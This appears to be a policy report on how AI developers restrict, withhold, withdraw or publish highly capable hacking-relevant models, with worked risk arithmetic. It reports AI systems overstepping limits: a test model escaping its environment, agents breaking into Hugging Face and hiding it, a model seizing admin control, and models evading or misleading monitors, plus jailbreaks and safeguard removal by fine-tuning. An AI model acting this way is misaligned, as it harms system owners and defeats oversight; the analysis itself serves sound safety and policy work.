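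On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to its list of partners, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on that organisation alone could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic also thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, far more than the roughly 200 partners on the list.

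Anthropic also had to consider misalignment. During internal use, an early version of Mythos Preview escaped a closed test environment and posted on public websites how it had done so. Anthropic considered the final version its best-aligned model so far, but still warned partners not to leave it unsupervised where a mistake would be hard to reverse.

Google made a similar choice on 30 September 2026 with Gemini 4 Argon. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents it as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence. Google planned to first give selected defenders and its own teams a version without safeguards against hacking, and later release one with safeguards, starting with paying developers and subscribers to its top consumer plan (Help Net Security, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, 2026). It set no date for releasing the version with safeguards,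 according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, and forbade partners to resell or share their access. By early November, Google had begun giving vetted defenders the version without safeguards, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026).

The head start helped defenders. The security company Wiz used Argon to find a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide. The flaw exposed sensitive personal information, and earlier models had missed it. Google did not say whether anyone had repaired it. But Google also designed Argon for legal and financial work, so lawyers and accountants had to wait because of a hacking ability they would never use.

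### Verified users

OpenAI verifies users through Daybreak, a programme for people who defend computer systems. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists the controls: identity checks, account security, monitoring, limits on use and legal declarations. Since September, individual members have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that makes a stolen password useless on its own.

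Daybreak has two levels. Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code or investigating a break-in. Red is for work that involves building attacks, as when a bank hires a team to try to break into its systems. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI offered the following:

| Level | Who can apply | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | No access |
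| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals | Standard safeguards | No access |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

OpenAI reviews every application, and a contract doesn't guarantee approval. Approval takes effect only when an administrator switches Daybreak on for particular staff or projects. Members may not resell their access, build it into products for customers, or test a system without its owner's permission.

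GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI launched on 5 November, is the most tightly controlled model in the programme. OpenAI trained it for advanced work on software flaws and rated it Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI gave it first to a few Red customers and planned to extend it to the rest within weeks.

ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber, which requires extra approval, completed 95% of a set of tasks that involve attacking systems remotely. GPT-6 Astra with Daybreak Blue refused all of them. GPT-6 Cyber also built working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. GPT-5.6 Sol did so for 166 with the same set-up. According to Shao, 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown.

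Reports differ on how many of these flaws have been fixed. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing the trade publication CyberScoop, reports that the owners had patched everything. ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI had sent the Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with suggested fixes and was still working on others. ETV Bharat's more detailed account seems more likely, since several hundred kernel fixes take a long time to review.

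OpenAI added further controls for GPT-6 Cyber. It monitors the model continuously for misalignment and, for high-risk tools, accepts connections only from approved network addresses, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*. In OpenAI's tests, the model avoided exploiting services outside its permitted scope 99.93% of the time without the instructions that OpenAI uses in the product, and 100% of the time with them. The figure for GPT-5.6 Cyber was 94.49%.

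A developer can give access to far more people by verifying applicants than by choosing a list of partners. OpenAI says Daybreak includes thousands of security professionals. But somebody has to review every application, and members have to accept monitoring of work that may involve their customers' secrets.

### Blocked functions for everyone else

A developer can avoid vetting most users by releasing a model to everyone with its most dangerous functions blocked. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. For security work, the public version is limited to defensive tasks, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). A lawyer or an accountant could use Astra without a hacking expert vetting them first.

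The blocked abilities are still in the model, however, so the public is protected only as long as the blocks work. Irregular, working with OpenAI, gave Astra 226 hacking challenges that used real systems. Astra solved 86 of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

OpenAI trains its models to refuse some requests and also uses separate systems to screen requests. In OpenAI's August figures, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of a set of advanced hacking requests with both safeguards in place. With Daybreak Blue, which turns off the screening, it answered 2.0%, so the trained refusals alone blocked nearly all of these requests. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, answered 95.0%.

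The two blocks are still worth having together, because a jailbreak that defeats the refusals may not get past the screening. If OpenAI flags an account as potentially high-risk, GPT-6 Astra also refuses a wider range of dual-use requests from that account.

Anthropic offers one model under two names. Fable has stricter safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos has looser ones and is for approved users. The names show which safeguards a customer has. Because the underlying model is the same, a jailbreak of Fable could give an ordinary user much of what Mythos offers, and any misalignment may appear in both. The US government's order to suspend Fable 5 also covered Mythos 5.

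### How a classifier decides

A classifier scores each request, and sometimes the draft answer too, for how likely it is to be harmful. The developer chooses a cut-off, and the system blocks or flags everything that scores above it. A lower cut-off catches more harmful requests but also more innocent ones. No cut-off separates the two perfectly, because a defender and an attacker may both ask for a program that tests whether a server has a certain flaw.

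Even a very accurate classifier makes far more false accusations than correct ones when misuse is rare. Suppose users send 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. The classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It stops 99 harmful requests and flags about 50,000 innocent ones:

*share of flags that are correct = harmful requests flagged ÷ all requests flagged = 99 ÷ 50,099 ≈ 0.2%*

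Only about one flag in 500 is correct, although the classifier labels 99.5% of requests correctly. Checking every flag would take an employee about 1,670 hours at two minutes each.

The developer could raise the cut-off or send every flagged request to a slower, more careful second check. The figures below are invented to show the trade-off:

| Arrangement | Harmful requests stopped | Innocent requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
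|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier, as above | 99 | 50,000 | 0.2% |
| Higher cut-off: catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.05% | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| Second check: keeps 95% of harmful flags and 1% of innocent ones | 94 | 500 | 16% |

The second check does much better here because it looks again only at the suspicious requests. It would help less in practice if both checks made the same mistakes, such as treating every mention of an exploit as an attack.

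The 0.5% rate is also an average over all users, and false flags fall mostly on people whose work resembles misuse. If 200,000 of the 10 million requests came from legitimate security workers and they received all 50,000 false flags, the classifier would stop one in four of their requests. OpenAI acknowledges that its screening can block legitimate defensive work, and Daybreak Blue is partly a remedy for this. The August announcement gives no rate for these errors, though a security team would need one to estimate how much of its work would be blocked.

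The harm from a false flag depends on how the developer responds to it. A warning or a request for more detail takes a minute of the user's time, while a closed account could stop a company's work for days. A developer can therefore act on weaker evidence when the response is mild, but it needs much stronger evidence before it bans anyone.

### How restrictions fail

Unapproved people can gain access through an approved account. A thief might steal a login, an employee might lend one to a friend, or a partner might secretly resell access. The chance of at least one such failure grows quickly with the number of accounts. Suppose each partner organisation has a 1% chance of a failure in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one failure that year is then about 39% with 50 partners and about 87% with 200, roughly the size of Glasswing after its expansion.

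A developer that expands access should therefore assume that someone will eventually misuse an account. Hardware keys and approved network addresses make stolen passwords less useful, but they don't prevent misuse by an authorised employee. To catch that, the developer needs to monitor for activity that no longer fits a customer's stated purpose, such as a hospital's security team attacking a bank.

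Theft of the weights would be far worse, because none of these controls would work on the thief's copy. The risk of theft depends less on the number of approved users than on how many people and machines can reach the weights, so a developer with a careful access programme could still have them stolen from its own offices or data centres.

Outsiders can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing the model itself, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation, and companies often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that distillation without permission can reproduce a model's main abilities without its safety measures.

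Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate Judiciary Committee that Anthropic had linked three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, to more than 16 million exchanges from over 24,000 accounts. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which could pass for a busy customer's normal use, so limits on single accounts are a weak defence against such a campaign.

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week over attempts to copy its models. It was especially concerned about its models' hidden reasoning, the steps a model writes before it answers, which can contain more than the answer. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes tests in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request. They succeeded in an average of 54.0% of cases against GPT-6 Astra with its original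 safeguards, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

These are large improvements, but OpenAI ran the tests itself, and real attackers may find other methods. If the 0.2% applied to every attempt, an attacker who made a million attempts would still recover 2,000 pieces of reasoning.

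It is less clear how much hiding the reasoning protects. OpenAI trained two copies of a student model on another model's coding and defensive security work. One copy saw the exact reasoning, and the other saw only what an ordinary user sees, including summaries. The copy that saw the reasoning usually did better on hacking tests at the start. After further training, it did better only with the largest amount of computing power OpenAI tried, and the other copy did better with less, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. OpenAI concluded that hiding the reasoning may limit the transfer of hacking abilities. On these results, hiding it seems a modest obstacle for anyone who can collect enough ordinary answers.

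Blocking some functions protects less against copying than limiting who can use the model. OpenAI thinks a student model that learns from many harmless coding answers may pick up skills that also work in an attack, so a copier might get those skills from Astra even if it refused every forbidden request. Collecting millions of answers would be much harder if only 200 named partners could use the model.

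Some people in the field think the companies overstate the problem. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, from a blog whose author helps build open models, describes distillation as a standard technique and its use on rivals' models as a long-standing grey area. When a lawyer asked Elon Musk in court about his own company, xAI, he said that AI companies generally do it. The companies also have a commercial reason to stop rivals from copying them. That motive doesn't make the safety concern false, since a copy without safeguards is dangerous either way, but it is a good reason to ask for evidence that copied models have gained dangerous abilities, which a count of suspicious accounts can't show.

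### Who gets the benefit first

Restricted access gives some defenders an advantage over others. *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O’Shei, 2026) points out that large companies rely on open-source projects that have no corporate security budget. The companies get the new tool, while the volunteers who maintain those projects may first encounter it through a flood of reports about flaws in their code. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, was already spending hours a day on AI-generated reports in early 2026.

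The early customers fit this description. The first to receive GPT-5.6 Cyber included Accenture, Cisco, CrowdStrike, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and PwC, according to The Hacker News (2026). Independent researchers can't apply for Daybreak Red. Some researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

Price is another barrier. Suppose a project wants a model to read 200 million tokens of code and reports and write 10 million. This would cost $6,250 at the prices Glasswing charges after the free credits run out. GPT-6 Cyber would cost $5,000 at the prices given in C5N's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6 Cyber, una inteligencia artificial capaz de hallar fallas críticas*, and Argon would cost $500 at its introductory price. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel cost $1.2 million, which few volunteer projects could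 pay.

Countries can make the same complaint. American companies decide who gets access, and access in more than 15 countries still leaves out most of the world. A government on poor terms with Washington has to defend its hospitals without these models, though the patients are not at fault.

The best reply is that repairs also protect people who have no access to the model. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people in countries with no approved partner. Giving the model first to those who maintain widely used software may therefore protect more people than handing out the same number of accounts by lottery. The companies have also spent money on those they left out. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, and OpenAI is using its own computing power to find and fix open-source flaws for free. OpenAI has announced a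 $1 billion initiative for people who protect critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems.

This reply works well only for shared software. An update to Firefox won't repair a billing system that a town's water company wrote for itself. Free reports also help a volunteer only if they come with a tested repair, since otherwise they add to the backlog. A developer could answer much of the objection by reserving places for small maintainers, paying for the time they spend on repairs and publishing its selection criteria. Anthropic has said it will give priority to maintainers of critical open-source software when it expands access later.

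### What should open the next stage

Detecting no misuse in a small first stage is only weak evidence that wider access would be safe. Suppose 200 partners use a model for six months and the developer detects no misuse. The rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 1.5% for the share of such organisations that would misuse it over the same period. If the developer then admitted 10,000 similar organisations, it might face as many as 150 cases. The real number could be higher, because the developer probably admitted the most trustworthy applicants first.

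Detecting no misuse also means little if the monitoring doesn't work. The developer can check this by asking trusted testers to behave like dishonest customers and counting how many the monitors catch. If the monitors miss half, finding no misuse at the current stage is no reason to expand access.

Before opening a model to the public, the developer needs evidence that its safeguards can stop attackers who adapt and try many times. Anthropic planned to try its new safeguards on a less dangerous Claude Opus model before using them on models like Mythos, which lets it learn from failures that do less damage. The developer should also know how often the safeguards refuse legitimate security workers, because safeguards that stop attackers only by refusing most of these workers' requests will drive the workers to other models.

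For a programme meant to help defenders, the number of flaws repaired matters more than the number found. Suppose partners have 10,000 serious flaws left to repair and fix 500 a week. They need 20 weeks to finish, even if they find no more. Releasing the model to everyone after five weeks would give attackers a tool for finding the remaining 7,500. If repairs have stalled, the developer should pay for more repair work before it lets more people use the model to search for flaws.

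Rival models can change how long a developer should restrict access. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. By then, waiting for perfect safeguards would mostly keep the model from defenders. The developer should therefore set a date to review each stage, and state beforehand which results would lead it to expand, maintain or withdraw access.

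## Withholding or withdrawing a model

A developer can restrict access to a model only if it trusts some group of users or some set of the model's functions. Otherwise, it can withhold the model, or withdraw it if it is already public. In 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic withheld several new models, and the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch.

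| | GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic's newest models | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was wrong | The model did not reliably stay within what its users had authorised | Safeguards against misuse were too weak for such capable models | Researchers at Amazon got past a safeguard |
| Who decided | OpenAI | Anthropic | The US government |
| On what evidence | Concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers | Anthropic's judgement of its own safeguards | A report that hardly anyone outside could read |
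| What would end the hold | A model that meets OpenAI's standard for staying within scope | Better systems for detecting and preventing misuse | The government's approval |
| What followed | A successor came out six or seven weeks later | The pause was still in force when Anthropic disclosed it on 30 November | Access returned after about 18 days |

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it was holding the model back. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour.

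An agent's usefulness and its safety flaws are hard to separate. Trying another route after every error helps when a link is broken, but the same habit leads the agent to bypass access controls when the user doesn't have permission to open a file. Training the agent to give up more easily would reduce unauthorized access but also make it worse at its job.

OpenAI withheld only the larger of the two models. It sold GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model for everyday work, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* uses for comparison. The larger model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November.

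The system card gives only indirect evidence that OpenAI had repaired the fault by then. GPT-6.2 Astra's alignment scores are similar to those of GPT-6 Astra, the model before the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, but this doesn't show how much OpenAI improved on GPT-6.1. Suppose GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra each exceed their permissions in 3% of test tasks. The repair was large if GPT-6.1 Astra did so in 9% of tasks and small if it did so in 4%, but the published comparison would be the same in both cases.

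According to the card, which thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. Thezvi expects such monitoring to soon have little value in the cases that matter most. OpenAI expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthened the containment of models in internal training and testing. Some of the protection therefore depends on controls around the model continuing to work.

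Withholding a model is much easier for a company that has a better one nearly ready. Customers seem to have lost little from the delay. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, and its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, was 20% cheaper per token. By OpenAI's figures, the replacement also scored 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

### Anthropic's pause on general release

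Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November that the company had postponed some launches because its safeguards weren't strong enough to prevent misuse, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. The pause will last until Anthropic's systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard. It doesn't cover all of the company's products, and Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier, on 9 November.

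A classifier that was good enough for one model can be too weak for the next even if it catches exactly the same share of harmful requests, because each request it misses can now do more damage:

*expected harm per harmful request = share of harmful requests missed × harm from a missed request*

Suppose the classifier misses 1% of harmful requests, and each miss causes $1,000 of damage on average. The expected harm is $10 per harmful request. If a more capable model raises the average damage to $50,000, the developer has to cut the miss rate from 1% to 0.02% to keep the expected harm at $10. Anthropic hasn't said what standard it is aiming for, so outsiders can't tell how far it is from meeting it.

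Many headlines were about a different measure Amodei announced in the same essay. Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the early stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The delay gives the company time to protect its model weights from theft and to improve alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted it.

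Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company is using the time to move well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring. It has also set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though that number means little without knowing how serious the issues were. Smaller-scale research continues, and Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

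Neither measure can replace the other. Starting a model's training six weeks later doesn't improve the classifiers on models that already exist, and withholding those models from customers doesn't stop a thief from copying their weights.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because no existing safeguards were sufficient. It released Fable 5 publicly on 9 June and attributed the change to its new safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out how quickly the change had come.

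Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House about a way round those safeguards. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, was responding to the administration's request for feedback, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which summarises Politico's reporting. Senior officials spent much of the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to take Fable 5 down voluntarily. Amodei argued that the problem was narrow and that the officials had misunderstood it. They gave the company 90 minutes, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, and one official later called what followed "a last resort".

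At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

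Export controls were a poor fit for the problem because a jailbreak works equally well for Americans and foreigners. Officials probably chose export controls because they could take effect the same day.

The evidence was also weak. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including the company's own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, this jailbreak added almost no risk.

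Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, agreed with it. She was apparently the only outside expert to have read Amazon's report, and she said it should never have triggered export controls. thezvi quotes her at length in *The Once And Future Fable #3* and shares her view of the evidence, though he thinks Anthropic should have taken the model down.

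The officials had some reason to act before they had proof. Anthropic had spent two months explaining why models of this class were too dangerous for the public, and then one of its largest investors reported a way past the protections. A narrow jailbreak can be the first sign of a wider one. OpenAI also acted before it had proof when it treated GPT-6 Astra as possibly Critical in August.

But OpenAI knew what it was worried about. The Commerce Department's letter gave no details of its concern, as Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and a developer can't fix a flaw that nobody has described to it. Anthropic also objected that every safeguard in the industry has some narrow weakness, so a government that recalled models on this ground would have to recall all of them. That objection is hard to answer. A rule that any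 jailbreak justifies withdrawal would in effect ban capable models, and a government that wants such a ban should argue for it openly.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. But it also flags harmless coding requests more often than before. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tried the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

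Anthropic also promised the government that it would give official evaluators early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, warn the government quickly about serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard. Mythos 5 became available again only to a group of American organisations that the government had approved on 26 June.

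The new classifier therefore dealt with a technique that seems to have posed little danger, and much of the burden fell on ordinary programmers. Anthropic adjusted its safety interventions again when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

### What a withdrawal needs

Anthropic and the White House had to argue about how serious the jailbreak was while a deadline was running. They would have had less to argue about if they had agreed beforehand on what would trigger a withdrawal. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four points:

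1. Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can already do.
2. Breadth: how many different kinds of attack it works for.
3. Ease of weaponisation: how little skill and effort a person needs to turn it into a real attack.
4. Discoverability: how easily someone else could find or obtain it.

Amazon's finding would score very low on capability gain if Anthropic's tests were right. But Anthropic proposed the scale after the dispute and may have chosen criteria that support its side. In the draft, Anthropic promises to begin countermeasures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, but its example is one that somebody is already using to devastate power grids or banks. By then it's too late to prevent the harm. A better trigger would be a universal jailbreak that an independent tester has confirmed, even if nobody has used it yet.

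Customers also need a fallback. Suppose an insurer uses a model to process 1,000 claims a day and loses access to it for 18 days. Without a replacement, 18,000 claims pile up. If an older model can handle 800 a day, the backlog is 3,600. The order didn't affect Anthropic's other models, so its customers could switch to Opus 4.8, but a business can switch quickly only if it has already tested the older model on its own work.

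A developer can often avoid a full withdrawal by sending only the risky requests to a weaker model. Jacobs reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that Anthropic did this as a stopgap until the new classifier was ready. The insurer's claims would be unaffected, but this approach works only if the developer can tell which requests are risky.

Fable 5's customers had no notice of the shutdown and no date for the model's return. In mid-June, prediction markets put the chance of its return by 1 July at about 55%, which was too uncertain for customers to plan a month's work. Long notice can be unsafe, because it gives attackers time to use a jailbreak before the model is withdrawn. A developer could promise in its contracts to give several weeks' notice for minor faults, while reserving the right to switch a model off immediately for severe ones.

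In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig also suggested that developers and their customers consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. Such checks might have let Anthropic keep its American customers online, but it would have had to collect proof of nationality from a very large number of people.

### What withholding leaves unsolved

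Withholding a model keeps it from malicious outsiders, but a model that exceeds its permissions, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, can still do so when the company's own engineers use it. They work with it on the computers that hold the company's most valuable secrets.

The worst known incident came from models in internal testing. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face and tried to conceal their actions, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its systems were responsible. OpenAI then paused some model development for two weeks.

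OpenAI tested the safeguards its public products had at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the breach. If that's right, the agents were more dangerous inside the company than they would have been in its public products. Testers often have to switch safeguards off, so an unreleased model may run with the least protection much of the time.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases in which models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, like OpenAI's, got into other organisations' systems during tests. Some incidents stay within the company, as when an experimental version of GPT-6 Astra gained administrator-level control over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure and staff didn't notice immediately.

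OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra describes a danger from models that help with AI research. Such a model could alter test results, put weaknesses into research software or mislead researchers about an experiment. This could be harder to notice than a break-in, whose victim may complain, because the model's work might look ordinary. If the model altered the results of a safety test, the developer could release the next model based on false evidence.

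As a partial remedy, Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the state of the art. During that time, it won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. The wait gives testers time to find faults before Anthropic uses the model to develop its successors, but they would miss any faults that take longer to appear.

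In late November, the news outlet Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were worried that their most advanced internal models might become too capable to release safely. According to Business Standard's summary of the report, unnamed sources said that some unreleased models were far more capable than the public ones, and that some had shown signs of hiding their reasoning or giving monitors misleading explanations. Some researchers thought the companies might have to restrict access to such models, while others questioned whether to keep training more capable ones before better safety methods exist.

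Nobody outside the companies can check what unnamed employees say about unreleased models. The claim about hidden reasoning is easier to believe than the rest, because OpenAI reported something similar about GPT-6.2 Astra. If it's true, the researchers who question further training have the better argument, since restricting customers' access doesn't stop a model from deceiving the people who monitor it inside the company. Amodei has accepted part of this point. He wants risk assessments to cover models that companies use only internally, according to Scripps News.

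### Whether outsiders can check a pause

A company that announces a pause gets credit for caution, so it's reasonable to ask how anyone could verify it. Tech Trenches, a software developer's blog, raises this objection to Anthropic's training delay. The blogger argues that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is finished. The blogger also notes that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading, so the products that earned money arrived on time.

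He does believe Anthropic postponed something. The company told investors in its 26 October prospectus that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The statement is fairly good evidence that the delay is real, but not that Anthropic used the time well.

The release pause is only slightly easier to check. Anyone can see that a company hasn't launched a model, but not whether the model was ready, so a company whose model was late for ordinary technical reasons could call the delay a safety measure.

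Independent evaluators inside the company could settle much of this, and Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with some. To confirm a pause, they would need the planned dates before the pause began, records of what the company's computers were training, and a log of who used the withheld model and for what. They would also need permission to publish their findings. METR spent August to October inside Anthropic studying how fast the company's models were improving. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

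## Publishing the weights of a model

When the US government objected to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic could switch the model off for everyone. It couldn't have done that if people had already downloaded the weights, because each copy runs without any contact with Anthropic.

### What the developer gives up

Account checks, limits on repeated attempts and classifiers run on the developer's servers, so a criminal who runs his own copy of the model avoids them. The model still has the refusals it was trained to give, but users can remove those by fine-tuning (training the model further). *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five with extra defences against such changes, and all 21 lost their safeguards while largely keeping their abilities. People who invent these defences often report that they withstand thousands of steps of further training,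 but earlier research cited in *TamperBench* found that the best ones last only several hundred steps in independent tests.

Most misusers don't have to remove a model's safeguards themselves. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that thousands of models with the safeguards already removed are available on Hugging Face. Honest users can also weaken the safeguards by accident. A clinic that fine-tunes a model on its own records might make it less careful without noticing. Özcan and colleagues report that standard tests often miss such changes.

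A developer can't repair a model after publishing its weights. It can publish a corrected version, but an attacker will keep the old one. Suppose a flaw causes $100,000 of harm a week and the developer discovers it after four weeks. On a hosted service, the developer can fix the flaw or close the service, and the total harm is about $400,000. If people keep using downloaded copies for two years, the total is about $10.4 million. Likewise, if a misaligned open-weight agent turns out to exceed its permissions, every user has to restrict and monitor their own copy, and many won't.

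### Testing the model as its worst user could make it

A developer that plans to publish weights has to test what a malicious user could turn the model into. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. In July 2025, days before the planned launch, its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release for more safety tests. He wrote that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", as Gizmodo reported. OpenAI published the weights in August.

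Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They removed the refusals from the larger of the two gpt-oss models, then trained it to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. They kept the altered versions inside OpenAI. Their main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High threshold in both areas.

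| Test | How the altered gpt-oss did |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology tests | One point better than o3 on one test, worse on the others |
| Outside biology tests by SecureBio | About the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse than o3, and hardly better than before the extra training |
| Simulated attacks on networks | No successes without hints, like every other model in the comparison |

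According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the altered model did not reach High. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss, so the marginal risk also looked small.

Wallace and colleagues may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. Their training sets were fairly small, they gave the model only simple tools, and they didn't put back the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. An attacker can also try many times. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional hacking puzzles. An attacker searching published code for flaws at home might well make that many attempts, but doing so on a live network would probably attract attention.

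METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods and made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI adopted. METR had marked six as urgent and considered five of those done. In the sixth, METR asked for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them with METR. Outsiders can therefore judge how hard OpenAI tried to make the model dangerous, but not whether its thresholds were sensible.

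The review also had a narrow scope. OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out in 14 business days. It didn't ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea, or about people with more resources than the imagined attacker. That second omission seems serious, because a biology company might retrain the model heavily for honest research and publish the result, and a criminal could then download work he could never have paid for. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions didn't change.

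Özcan and colleagues thought the delay might set a useful precedent, but objected that OpenAI was following its own rules with no outside oversight. Petropoulos and colleagues made the same objection to the study, and added that the baseline for a comparison with existing models changes as new models are released. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that small increases in risk from one release to the next could add up, and recommended that developers consider absolute risk as well.

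OpenAI's conclusion still seems well supported for a model of that period. The same test would give a different result for a model like GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical for cybersecurity even though no one trained it to do harm.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model that had never learned the dangerous material would be easier to publish safely. OpenAI tried a mild version of this with gpt-oss by roughly halving the text from several biology datasets. This seems to have achieved little, since Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without the cut.

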